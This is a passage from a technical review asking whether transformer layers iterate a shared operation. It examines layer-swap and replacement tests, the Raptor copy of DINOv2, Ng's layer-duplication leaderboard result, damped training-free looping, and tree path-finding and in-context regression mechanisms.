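Editing the stack gives better evidence, because it shows what a layer does to the model's predictions. The usual measure of damage is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token probabilities p and the edited model's probabilities q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

The sum runs over all tokens y, and the result is zero when the predictions are identical. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, distinguishes two ways of swapping layers i and j. Replacement copies one layer's weights into the other's place, so one layer runs twice and the other not at all. Interchange makes the two layers trade places. Averaged over a set of prompts, the distances are

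replacement(i, j) = max[KL(p ‖ p(i←j)), KL(p ‖ p(j←i))]

interchange(i, j) = KL(p ‖ p(i↔j))

where p(i←j) is the prediction after layer j's weights overwrite layer i's. Interchange shows only whether the order matters, so the stored corrections pass it. Replacement comes closer to testing for the same operation, and the stored corrections fail it badly. Interchange did no more damage than replacement in any pair that Garcia tested, and the gap between them widened as two Pythia models (a family of open language models) went through training. A study that only reorders layers can therefore make them look more alike than they are.

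Layers that do almost nothing pass both tests, so the results should be compared with those from skipping the same layers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that swapping neighbouring middle layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models does less harm than deleting them. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) found a similar result when it ran the middle layers in reverse or random order. These layers evidently contribute something even out of order, but *Transformer Layers as Painters* concludes that they perform different operations on a shared kind of state, which would not count as iteration.

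A model can also contain a loop even if swapping its layers damages its output. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) compares fully looped models with depth-grown ones, which developers enlarge during training by duplicating middle layers. The looped models were more sensitive to the order of their layers. This makes sense if the loop contains several layers with different jobs. If the layers run A B C D A B C D, swapping A with B may ruin the result, while swapping the two A layers changes nothing, so a test that swaps only neighbouring layers would miss the loop.

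Repeating a layer tests whether it can work on its own output. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) describes an extreme version of this test, in which one layer of BERT runs 12 times in place of the whole stack. Layers 2 to 5 did best, and the higher layers failed. But a layer that fails alone might still belong to a loop of several layers, just as A in the example may need B, C and D to prepare its next input.

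### Testing whether layers depend on each other

Kim and Lim use skipping to test the other half of the definition, that each layer works on the result of the one before. Let g_i(h) be the change that layer i makes to a state h. For an earlier layer i and a later layer j, they compute

δ(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

which is the difference that layer i's update makes to layer j's. For the first two steps of Newton's rule from 1, this is −0.083 − 0.5 = −0.583. For the stored corrections it is zero, because the second correction is the same whatever the first one did.

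With three or more layers, some of the effect may come from pairs within the set. Kim and Lim remove it by running every subset S of a set of layers T, skipping the rest, and combining the outputs F_S:

U_T(h) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) F_S(h)

The part of the output that depends on three layers all being present can be isolated by taking the output with all three, subtracting the outputs with each pair, adding back the outputs with each single layer, and subtracting the original input. Doing this for k layers takes 2^k runs, so the analysis stopped at six layers.

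They applied this to neighbouring layers in seven language models at different stages of training. In Pythia-6.9B, the three-layer effect grew over training from 0.11 to 0.54 times the size of the last layer's update. Deleting this component from the residual stream multiplied perplexity by 809, while deleting a random vector of equal length only doubled it. Deleting the component did more damage than deleting a random vector in all 35 comparisons across models and set sizes, though the difference was often small in Amber-7B. Trained layers therefore don't behave like stored corrections.

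One layer can depend on another without repeating its computation. If one layer identifies the city a sentence is about and the next retrieves its country, the second depends completely on the first but does something different. Kim and Lim also found that pairs of layers with more similar states tended to interact less. This is what one would expect if many pairs have similar states because the earlier layer wrote very little, which leaves the later layer little to respond to.

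### Replacing many layers with a few shared ones

Jacobs and colleagues tested the "same operation" half more directly. Their block-recurrent hypothesis is that a few shared layers, each run several times in a row, can reproduce the state after *every* layer of a trained vision transformer. If f_ℓ(x) is the original state after layer ℓ for an image x, and B_1 to B_k are the shared layers, the hypothesis requires

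average of ‖f_ℓ(x) − B_k^(n_k)(… B_1^(n_1)(x))‖ ≤ ε

for some small error ε, where B^(n) means n runs of the same layer and the runs add up to ℓ. The number of layer executions stays the same. Matching all the intermediate states excludes a substitute that does most of the work in one place and only gets the final answer right.

They first decided which layers should share weights. Using 10,000 images, they measured the cosine similarity between all pairs of layers in the 12-layer base version of DINOv2. They scored each group of n neighbouring layers by adding up its pairwise similarities and dividing by n². For a given number of groups, an algorithm found the boundaries with the highest total score. The best split into two groups was layers 1–7 and 8–12. The best split into three was 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12, and the best split into four was 1–4, 5–7, 8–10 and 11–12.

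On a smaller image set with 100 classes, substitutes that used these boundaries often beat those with random boundaries by more than one standard deviation. In the original DINOv2, replacing a layer with another from its own group preserved accuracy, while using one from a different group made the model collapse. However, layers in the same group tend to be closer together, which could explain part of that difference.

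The substitute, called Raptor, learned to copy DINOv2's states in two stages. At first, each shared layer trained separately on

λ × (error from the true state) + (1 − λ) × (error from its own state)

The layer predicts the next state from DINOv2's true state for the left-hand error, and from its own previous prediction for the right-hand error, so its mistakes can build up in the second case. Jacobs and colleagues lowered λ from 0.5 to zero over the first five of 20 passes through the data. They then connected the shared layers and trained the whole sequence on its own predictions.

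The model had to be trained on its own predictions as well as the true states. With three shared layers, training only from the true states gave 3.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Adding the error from the model's own predictions raised this to 72.7 per cent. Giving each layer its current depth then raised accuracy to 75.2 per cent, putting extra weight on the summary token raised it to 76.7, the joint stage to 82.4, and retraining the final classifier to 83.0.

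Raptor kept most of DINOv2's classification accuracy but lost more on tasks that need detail at every point of the image:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth-estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 shared layers | 81.2 | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 shared layers | 83.0 | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 shared layers | 83.2 | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, small version | 80.9 | 44.6 | 0.600 |
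| DINOv2, base version (the original) | 84.5 | 47.5 | 0.578 |

Two shared layers keep 96 per cent of the original model's classification accuracy but only 83 per cent of its score for segmentation (labelling every region of an image). The small version of DINOv2 beats all three substitutes on segmentation and depth estimation. So the approximation is good, but some differences between layers still matter.

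### What strengthens the effect, and what a good fit can hide

Jacobs and colleagues also trained small vision transformers from scratch to see where the pattern comes from. Stochastic depth, which skips each layer at random with a fixed probability during training, made the states of different layers more alike and made the networks easier for Raptor to copy. This is probably because a layer whose predecessor is sometimes missing must handle input from several depths, which pushes neighbouring layers towards similar computations. Stochastic depth also improved the accuracy of both the networks and their copies, although training became erratic at skipping rates of 0.7 and above. When they let a network memorise its training images, Raptor copied it well until overfitting began and then got worse, particularly on the summary token.

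In one control, Raptor reconstructed the states of untrained networks better than those of trained ones. A network with random weights hasn't learned an iterative algorithm, so accurate reconstruction alone isn't evidence of one. Any claim about learned iteration needs a comparison with an untrained network and evidence that the copy preserves useful abilities. The copies of DINOv2 do preserve them, so that result is more informative than the reconstruction scores alone.

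Even a copy that works doesn't prove that the original model iterates, because a shared rule can reproduce every intermediate state of a system that doesn't. With a starting guess of 1, for example, Newton's rule exactly matches the guesses produced by the stored corrections. Jacobs and colleagues therefore go too far in regarding a match at every intermediate state as strong evidence for "true computational equivalence".

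Varied inputs make such an accident less likely, and Raptor had to match DINOv2 on many images. But a flexible shared layer could also learn to detect its current depth and perform a different computation at each depth. DINOv2's states grow longer with depth, which could serve as a signal, and Raptor also receives the layer number, which it uses to rescale the results of each run. The layer number added only 2.5 points of accuracy at the stage where Jacobs and colleagues tested it, so most of Raptor's success doesn't seem to depend on it. It is still unknown whether Raptor infers depth without the layer number.

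Nobody appears to have published the same test on a language model, which would involve training a few shared layers to reproduce all of the model's intermediate states. In the closest work, McLeish and colleagues converted ordinary language models into looped ones. They trained the looped models to predict text, so the intermediate states could differ from those of the original models. The conversions show that layers from an ordinary model can learn to loop with further training, but not that they were already iterating.

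### Reading intermediate results

If a model solves a problem step by step, the partial answers may be visible in its middle layers. To test this, researchers choose a task with known intermediate values and read the state at each layer, using a lens or a small classifier trained to recognise those values. The values should appear in the order of the steps, from earlier layers to later ones.

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes a test that Gurnee and colleagues ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had to compute 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence. The Jacobian lens, which interprets a model's internal state by its average effect on later outputs, showed 9 and then 7. Dehaene and Naccache, both neuroscientists, take this kind of mental arithmetic as a sign that successive layers carry out serial steps.

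Serial steps need not be iterative, though. Squaring 3 and subtracting 2 are different operations, and a stack with a separate layer for each would give the same readings. A task that repeats one operation, such as following a chain of "the mother of", would be a better test, but different layers could still carry out the repeated steps in different ways. The readings may also be by-products that later layers never use. A true loop also need not show steady progress. Blayney and colleagues found that within each of Ouro's later passes, the accuracy of the logit lens falls and then recovers.

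### Changing an intermediate result

Researchers can test whether later steps use a value by reading it at one layer, substituting a different value, and letting the remaining layers run. If the model iterates, the later states should be those that the same operation would produce from the new value. This is the last test in the square-root table, which Newton's rule passes and the stored corrections fail.

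According to Dehaene and Naccache, Gurnee and colleagues made a substitution of this kind in Claude while it was reading a Spanish passage, replacing its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model then answered "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" when asked for the word for "hello", and named the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the country's currency before the euro. It still continued the passage in Spanish. The substituted value affected some later computations but not others, so the model must have had another source of information about the language. The experiment shows that later steps can depend on an intermediate result, but it doesn't involve a repeated operation.

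Even on a suitable task, a successful substitution does not show that the layers apply the same operation, because four layers with quite different weights could each respond correctly to a changed input by different methods. Combining the substitution with a replacement test would give stronger evidence. If the layer that normally carries out step 3 also gives the right result when it replaces the layer for step 2, and does so for values that the experimenter has changed, the two layers probably apply the same operation. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the layer might perform the right operation but need its input in a different form.

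## Can an ordinary model's middle layers be run twice without retraining?

Running some of an ordinary model's middle layers twice can slightly raise its test scores, even though the model wasn't trained for this. But most choices of layers lower the scores, and the best-tested method weakens the second run so much that it hardly counts as a repetition. The gains are therefore weaker evidence that the layers iterate than they seem.

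### Ng's seven repeated layers

In mid-2024, David Noel Ng, a developer working with two gaming graphics cards, reached first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of thousands of openly available models. Ng (2026) later explained that he had done no training. He took a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and duplicated seven of its middle layers so that every token ran through them twice. He called the method RYS, for "Repeat Your Self".

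Ng found the block by trial and error. In his notation, a pair (i, j) means that layers i to j − 1, counting from 0, run twice, so a six-layer model with (2, 4) runs its layers in the order 0 1 2 3 2 3 4 5. He scored each candidate block on two quick tests. One was hard arithmetic, mostly cube roots, and the other was EQ-Bench, in which a model judges how strongly people in a described scene feel various emotions.

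The leaderboard used six other tests. The "before" figures below are worked out from the percentage changes that Ng published with the model.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.6 | 80.0 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning puzzles) | 57.3 | 58.8 |
| MATH, level 5 (competition problems) | 36.0 | 39.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.4 | 17.9 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 20.1 | 23.7 |
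| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 49.0 | 49.2 |
| Average | 43.6 | 44.8 |

Ng didn't use these tests to choose which block of layers to repeat, so the improvement can't come from fitting the block to the leaderboard. But the improvement is only about one point on average, nearly all of it from MuSR and MATH, and the model became slightly worse at following instructions. This small gain was enough for first place because the margins at the top of the leaderboard were narrow.

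### The search on a newer model

In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng (2026) repeated the experiment on the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. He tried single blocks, then ran each layer by itself two to eight times in a row. He also combined blocks by beam search, keeping the best 24 candidates at each stage and extending them with further blocks. The search covered 3,024 combinations. Finally, he trained a statistical model on 4,643 measured variants, used it to rank two million more, and measured the top 100.

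All these searches used only 16 arithmetic questions and 16 emotional scenarios. Ng then retested about 100 of the best variants from each method, 397 in all, on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 scenarios. Four were on what he calls the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other variant was both smaller and better. The table compares these four with the winners of the earlier searches. The gains are on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

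| Layers run twice | Extra layers | Questions | Arithmetic gain | EQ gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–34 | 11 | 16 + 16 | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| 28–33 and 43–44 | 8 | 16 + 16 | 0.098 | 0.123 | 0.221 |
| Four blocks | 31 | 16 + 16 | 0.112 | 0.128 | 0.240 |
| 33 | 1 | 120 + 139 | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| 31–33 | 3 | 120 + 139 | 0.021 | 0.097 | 0.118 |
| 30–34 | 5 | 120 + 139 | 0.028 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
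| 26–33 | 8 | 120 + 139 | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.129 |

The blocks that scored highest at first did much worse when retested on new questions. None kept a summed gain above 0.129, since any that had would also have been on the frontier. The best single block, layers 24–34, therefore lost at least 39 per cent of its apparent gain. The new questions included more square roots and fewer cube roots, which may explain part of the fall, but some fall is normal when someone picks the highest of thousands of noisy scores.

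The small tests could also miss a real gain. When Ng ran single layers repeatedly, the best improvement on the 16 emotional scenarios was 0.013, for layer 27, so running layer 33 twice must have gained at most that much. On the 139 scenarios, it gained 0.095. The larger test is more reliable, so a gap this wide means the small tests were a poor guide to which layers to repeat.

Ng interprets the results as evidence for circuits, groups of layers that carry out a complete operation and must run together. He compares repeating a single layer to repeating one step of a seven-step recipe. His later measurements don't fit this well, because repeating layer 33 alone gives 87 per cent of the best summed gain. If layers 26 to 33 had to run together, repeating only the last one should help little.

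Ng also offers a reason why the model still works when its middle layers run twice. He gave the model a factual sentence and a line of poetry, each in English and in Chinese, and compared the states at every layer by cosine similarity. Translations of the same sentence had an average similarity of 0.92, while different sentences in the same language had 0.88. In the middle of the stack, meaning seemed to affect the states more than language did. Ng then subtracted the average of the four states and found that different sentences in the same language had negative similarity. He takes this as a sign that the model actively separates content from language, but the subtraction makes the four vectors sum to zero, so some pairs must have negative similarity in any model.

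If the middle layers share a common format, an earlier layer can still process a later layer's output. This would explain why running the middle layers twice does little harm, but not why it would help.

### Weakening the second run

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, tested repetition on seven families of open models and found that plain repetition usually hurts. In one comparison across 16 tasks, running a block of layers six times cut average accuracy from 55.6 to 37.9 per cent. This is compatible with Ng's result, because he searched thousands of blocks for the few that helped, while Chen, Li and colleagues mostly repeated a fixed group near the middle.

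Their remedy is to make each run count for less. Let g(x) be the state after one run of the block and F(x) = g(x) − x the change that the run makes. Two runs then give

plain: x + F(x) + F(x + F(x))

damped: x + ½F(x) + ½F(x + ½F(x))

In the plain version, the second run adds its full change on top of the first run's. In the damped version, each run adds half of its change, so the total is the average of the two changes. With K runs, each adds 1/K of its change.

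A related rule, which Chen and colleagues call the uniform loop, averages the states before each new run. The first run gives g(x), and the second starts halfway between x and g(x). In February 2026, Lys and colleagues proposed a similar approach called inner-loop inference, which also repeats a chosen range of layers in an unmodified model. They reported modest gains.

The table shows how much these choices matter by comparing Newton's rule for √2 with a stored correction that always adds 0.5. Both start from 1.

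| | One run | Two plain runs | Two damped runs | Two averaged runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's rule | 1.5 | 1.4167 | 1.3375 | 1.425 |
| Stored correction | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

For Newton's rule, which iterates, the plain second run is by far the best of the two-run versions, and damping removes most of the benefit. For the stored correction, the plain second run overshoots, while damping gives exactly the result of a single run. A model that does badly with plain repetition and well with damped repetition therefore looks more like the stored correction than Newton's rule.

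The rule that Chen and colleagues recommend stays even closer to the original model. It mixes the damped result with the ordinary output of one run:

output = β g(x) + (1 − β) × (damped result)

With β = 1 the model is unchanged, and with β = 0 it uses only the damped result. The standard recipe applies this method to the four middle layers with K = 3, which adds eight layer executions per token.

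### The block as a step in a differential equation

Chen and colleagues justify damping with an analogy from numerical analysis. A differential equation such as dx/dt = F(x) gives the rate at which x changes at each point. Euler's method solves it approximately by taking a step in the current direction, recalculating the direction and stepping again. A block that adds F(x) to its input takes one such step, of length 1. Running the block twice at full strength would carry the state to time 2, but the later layers were trained on states at time 1. Two half-steps also end at time 1, and they follow the equation's exact solution more closely than one full step does.

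This explains why plain repetition fails but not why damped repetition should beat a single run. Training fitted the later layers to the output of one full step, including its errors, and did not reward solving the equation accurately. In the paper's own toy example, a tiny network with three layers in its block, the error was 0.015 without repetition, 0.36 with two damped runs and 2.88 with two plain ones. With eight runs, the error was 1.04 for damped and 335 for plain. Damping made repetition less harmful, but the closer approximation it gave was still far worse than the single step the network had learned.

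Two results on language models also count against the theory. The first comes from widening the repeated block in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 28 layers. With two damped runs, average accuracy changed as follows:

| Layers in the block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change, in percentage points | +0.18 | +0.06 | +0.21 | +0.55 | −0.82 | −0.63 | −27.73 |

The equation applies equally to 28 layers and to four, so it doesn't explain this collapse. A more ordinary explanation is that the halfway state mixes token vectors with nearly finished predictions, which the first layers can't use.

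Chen and colleagues also tried several solvers that follow a curve much more accurately than Euler's method, but none reliably beat their own recipe. If accuracy were what mattered, these solvers should have helped more. The recipe itself holds the result near the original single step whenever β is above zero, and never reaches the exact solution, however many runs it uses. Damping probably works more by keeping the change small than by solving an equation.

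### Gains and losses across models

The largest reported gain is for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which rose from 57.1 to 59.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro and from 33.7 to 35.7 on GPQA. Across 45 combinations of model and test, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 changed by 0.3 or less, and six fell by more than 0.3. The losses were mostly in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters that were trained to copy larger ones.

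Chen and colleagues describe their recipe as fixed, with no tuning for individual models or tests, but they also say their main results show the best configuration for each model family. One of the reported gains, 1.8 points on GPQA for the smallest Llama model, comes from repeating an earlier block than the recipe specifies, so the results partly reflect choosing the configurations that scored best.

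GPQA is also a small test. Its main set has 448 questions, so Qwen's two-point gain amounts to nine more correct answers and Llama's gain to eight.

A cleaner test used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, for which Chen and colleagues chose the layers and two update rules before seeing any scores. With their main rule, accuracy rose on all eight question-answering tests, by 0.19 to 1.14 points, with an average gain of about half a point. Perplexity on a ninth test improved from 4.12 to 4.11. Nine small improvements are unlikely to be chance, although the tests overlap in what they measure. Half a point is the best available estimate of the method's gain when the settings are chosen in advance, but it comes from a single model.

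That model is a mixture of experts. Each of its layers has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Repeating a whole block can cause problems because the state changes slightly between runs, so the router may send a token to different experts. Chen and colleagues therefore repeat each layer before moving to the next, using the same experts for every run. In Moonlight, another mixture-of-experts model, repeating the whole block lowered the GPQA score by 2.0 points, while repeating layer by layer raised it by 0.9.

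The advantage wasn't consistent, however. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Qwen1.5-MoE gained 1.0 point when the whole block ran repeatedly and lost 1.4 when each layer ran repeatedly. The main results list a gain of 1.6 for the same model and test. The three-point spread between these configurations is larger than most of the gains the paper reports.

### Repeating only the early attention steps

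*Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Findings of EMNLP, 2025) found that repeating the *first* attention layers helped. This seems to conflict with Ng's finding that the earliest layers were among the worst to repeat, and with Chen and colleagues' finding that the best blocks in larger models were close to the middle.

*Layer Duplication in LLMs* repeated only attention, while Ng and Chen's group repeated whole layers, including the feed-forward step. If a layer is written as A F, for attention followed by feed-forward, repeating attention gives A A F and repeating the layer gives A F A F. With A A F, tokens collect information from their neighbours twice before the feed-forward step processes the result. This could help early in the stack, where a word split into several tokens still has to be put back together. Repeating only attention also avoids sending the feed-forward output back into an attention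 step that was trained on input from before that feed-forward step.

The results don't contradict each other, but no experiment has yet shown which difference matters. A direct comparison would repeat attention alone, feed-forward alone and both together at every depth of one model. Model size may also matter. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the best blocks to repeat in models below 1 billion parameters lay between a quarter and just over half of the way through the stack, earlier than in most of the larger models.

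### Other explanations for the gains

Ordinary models may tolerate an extra run of their middle layers. That would explain why 12 combinations hardly moved, but not why nine out of nine improved in the test with settings chosen in advance. Other researchers had already shown that many middle layers can be skipped or swapped with little damage, and Chen and colleagues reason that a layer that is safe to delete should also be safe to repeat. If a layer barely changes its input, running it twice barely changes the output, so scores should land slightly above or below the original.

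A useful control would replace the second run with a copy of an unrelated middle layer, or with the addition of a random vector that has the same norm as the change the second run makes. If scores rose just as much, the gain would not come from repetition.

Selection is a more serious problem, at least for the large gains. If 3,000 variants had no real effect and their scores differed only through independent random errors, the best would still be expected to score about 3.5 standard errors above the average. With 16 questions, a single answer can change the score by as much as 0.06, so a search of this size will find large apparent gains even if repetition does nothing. Testing the winners on new questions removes most of this bias. Ng did this twice, on the leaderboard and on his larger test sets, and some of the gain remained both times. Selection probably explains the difference between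 a summed gain of 0.24 and one of 0.13, but not the 0.13 itself.

A third possibility is that the second run disrupts harmful habits left by fine-tuning. A model tuned to be helpful can, for example, agree too readily or misjudge its own confidence, which lowers its scores. If the repeated layers contribute to such a habit, disrupting them could raise scores without adding any useful computation. Ng's leaderboard model got worse at following instructions, which fits this explanation. It could also explain any gain on his emotional scenarios, where the model gives numerical ratings. A model that overrates every emotion would score better if the disruption merely lowered its ratings.

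Damage from fine-tuning is unlikely to fully explain the gains. Models without instruction training also improved when Chen and colleagues repeated their middle layers, by 0.57, 0.55 and 0.85 points at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with the better of two block sizes. These models may have other flaws, but not the ones that fine-tuning adds. The gains also appear on arithmetic, where it is harder to see what flaw the second run would be correcting.

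Skipping the layers would test the idea directly. If a block does useful work that a second run extends, removing it should lower the scores that repeating it raises. If the block's usual effect is harmful, removing it could raise them too. The test would need to use exactly the layers and tasks where repetition helps, because the average effect of skipping middle layers is weak evidence about one unusual block.

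### What a gain would show about iteration

A real gain from a plain second run shows that a block can take its own output as input and produce something the rest of the model can use, which is one requirement for a loop. It doesn't show that the unmodified model repeats anything. If the block's layers all do different jobs, the unmodified model has no loop there, but adding a second run could still help, for example by picking up facts that the first run missed.

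If running the layers twice doesn't improve the model, that is also only weak evidence against iteration. Each layer in an iterating stack may have adapted to the stage at which it normally runs, like the learned copies of Newton's rule with their slightly different weightings, so feeding a late result back into an early layer could make the output worse. And if the layers have already reached the answer, another run will leave it unchanged, as Newton's rule does once it reaches 1.41421. We would expect an unchanged score from a finished iteration, but also from a block that does nothing.

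Damped runs are even harder to interpret. Their total effect is about the size of a single run, so a gain means that a slightly adjusted version of the original change works better, not that the model benefits from another step. Chen and colleagues conclude that the repeated layers are not usefully contractive, meaning that running them again doesn't reliably pull different states closer together. Iteration doesn't require contraction by definition, but a block that refines an estimate towards a fixed answer should show it.

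In models built to loop, extra passes help mainly with problems that take several steps, and don't seem to help a model store more facts. With an ordinary model, however, Chen and colleagues found their most reliable gains on knowledge-heavy multiple-choice questions. A second run may therefore help an ordinary model retrieve what it already knows, or choose between similar answers, without adding steps to its reasoning.

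Questions that chain "the mother of" would again be a better test than general benchmarks. Suppose a model can follow two links without writing out the steps, but not three. If its middle layers carry out one link per run, running the right block twice should let it follow the third, and the new intermediate answer should appear in the residual stream during the second run. If the gain were the same for short and long chains, that would suggest better retrieval or calibration instead.

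## Do ordinary transformers learn to iterate on their own?

Small transformers can learn to repeat a step from layer to layer when they are trained on a task that calls for it. The evidence that large language models do this is weaker. They can still work when their middle layers are reordered, and their late layers gradually refine a prediction, but neither requires a repeated operation. Several experiments also suggest that these models rarely use their depth to chain many steps.

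### A transformer that climbs trees

The clearest case is a small model whose algorithm researchers have largely worked out. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, each with at most two children. The prompt lists the parent-to-child edges, then the goal and the root, and the model must write out the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

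Going down from the root is hard because a node can have two children, and choosing the one that leads to the goal may require looking further down the tree. The model learned to go up from the goal instead, which is easier because every node has only one parent. In the first layer, attention copies each parent into the position of its child, and copies the goal into the final position of the prompt. In each later layer, attention finds the edge that ends at the current node and copies that edge's parent into the final position. Layer 2 therefore finds the goal's parent, layer 3 its grandparent, and so on. Since the first layer only copies, a six-layer model can go up at most five edges this way.

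For longer paths, the model uses the positions of tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, as working memory. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. At these positions, the model traces partial paths upward from other nodes, even before the goal appears in the input, and later joins them.

One tree in the paper has root 9 and goal 11, and consists of two chains:

9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11

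9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2

The only real choice is the first one, between 1 and 7, but the goal is nine edges away. The table shows how three short climbs could determine which node to choose. The starting nodes of the register tokens, 6 and 13, are illustrative, although Brinkmann and colleagues found a register position that usually starts from node 6.

| After layer | Final position | Register token A | Register token B |
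|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 13 | 9 |

The final position has now climbed from 11 to 6, token A from 6 to 13, and token B from 13 to 9. The last two layers can join these segments at nodes 6 and 13 to form a complete path from 11 back to 9, so the first step down must be to node 1.

To test the climbing, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of a layer's attention with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the layer only finds that node, the replacement should not reduce performance. On paths of up to five edges, the model kept nearly all of its performance. On longer paths, the replacement still worked in the first four layers but not in the last two, which evidently do something else on those paths. Disturbing the register tokens had no effect on paths of up to four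 edges, very little at five, and a clear effect beyond that, as expected if the model needs the stored pieces only for long paths.

The climbing meets both parts of the definition of iterative computation, because successive layers perform nearly the same operation, each on the previous layer's result. But the evidence that the operation is the same is somewhat indirect. Brinkmann and colleagues traced the weights in detail only for the first two layers, since the feed-forward steps complicate the later ones, and they didn't test whether one layer's attention could replace another's. The model also uses a shortcut in its last two layers, which favour children of the current node that have children of their own. This improves its guesses when climbing fails, but it wouldn't help in the example, because both 1 and 7 have children.

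A looped model could in principle climb beyond five edges by running more passes. This ordinary transformer learned a partial substitute, making several short climbs in parallel. A model can also write the steps out. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies a similar tree task with a one-layer transformer that writes the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it, generating more text instead of using more layers.

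Steps don't always line up with layers this neatly. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) compares transformers with belief propagation, a known algorithm that takes seven steps on the synthetic data used for training. In an eight-layer transformer, the pattern of similarity between layers resembled the pattern between the algorithm's steps. Transformers of other depths showed the same pattern, stretched or compressed, as long as they had enough layers for the computation. Similar states are weak evidence of similar operations, but the result suggests that neighbouring layers in a deep model may carry out one step together instead of one each, which would be another reason they look alike.

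### Learning from examples in the prompt

Researchers have also looked for a known algorithm in in-context learning, where a model picks up a rule from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In the simplest version, the prompt contains pairs of numbers that follow y = wx, and the model has to predict y for a new x. According to von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, transformers can do this with the method that training itself uses. They start from a guess for w and adjust it repeatedly to reduce the error:

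w ← w + η Σ x_i (y_i − w x_i)

Here the sum runs over the examples in the prompt and η sets the size of the step. For a new input q, the step changes the prediction by

η Σ (x_i q)(y_i − w x_i)

This has the same form as an attention step, which sums contributions from earlier tokens, weighted by how well each token matches the current one. Here, each example contributes its remaining error, y_i − w x_i, with weight x_i q. A stack of attention layers can therefore carry out several steps of gradient descent, one per layer. The correspondence is exact only for attention without softmax, the operation that normally makes the weights positive and sum to one.

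Fu and colleagues later argued that trained transformers follow a form of Newton's method more closely. With S = Σ x_i², this method finds 1/S by repeating

z ← z(2 − S z)

and then takes w = z Σ x_i y_i. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), so that the correct w is 2. Starting both methods from an estimate of 1, with η = 0.1 and z = 0.1, gives these values of w:

| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
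|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.9375 |
| Newton's method | 1 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.9922 | 1.99997 |

At each step, gradient descent halves the relative error, while Newton's method squares it. A researcher can read the estimate after each layer of a trained transformer and check which pattern the errors follow more closely.

As with other readings of intermediate results, a match doesn't settle whether the layers apply the same operation. The main experiments also used models trained specifically on regression problems, which repeated correction solves well, and ordinary text has no such uniform structure. Theoretical work such as *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) concerns what the architecture can compute, not what a language model learns.

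### Swapping and deleting layers in language models

Researchers don't know in advance which algorithm to look for in a pretrained language model, so they have mostly altered its layers and measured how its predictions changed. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models without retraining them. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top predictions, and the middle layers were the most robust. The first layer was an exception, and deleting or swapping it made every model spread its probability over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

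Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them, so Lad and colleagues suspect that some of the operations commute, meaning their order doesn't matter. They add that this needs further experiments.

It is tempting to conclude that layers which can trade places must do the same thing. Let f and g be the changes that two neighbouring layers make to a state x. The two possible orders give

f first: x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

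g first: x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

The two orders give identical results if f and g are the same function, and nearly identical results whenever neither layer has much influence on the other. Suppose each layer's update changes the state by 5 per cent, and a 5 per cent change in a layer's input changes its update by 5 per cent. Swapping the layers then changes each update by only 0.25 per cent of the state, while deleting a layer removes the full 5 per cent. Small updates therefore make swapping safer than deletion even when the layers do unrelated work.

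Models that loop by design can also fail this test. Kapl and colleagues' fully looped model did in *From Growing to Looping*, but their version that looped only the middle layers, with four unshared layers at each end, was about as robust as an ordinary model. Interchangeable layers are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for iteration.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that *Transformer Layers as Painters* and similar studies found middle layers to be robust, with one notable exception, mathematics. Disturbing the layers should do more harm when a calculation needs its steps in a certain order. So the layers are least interchangeable on the tasks where iteration would be most useful.

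### Refinement without repetition

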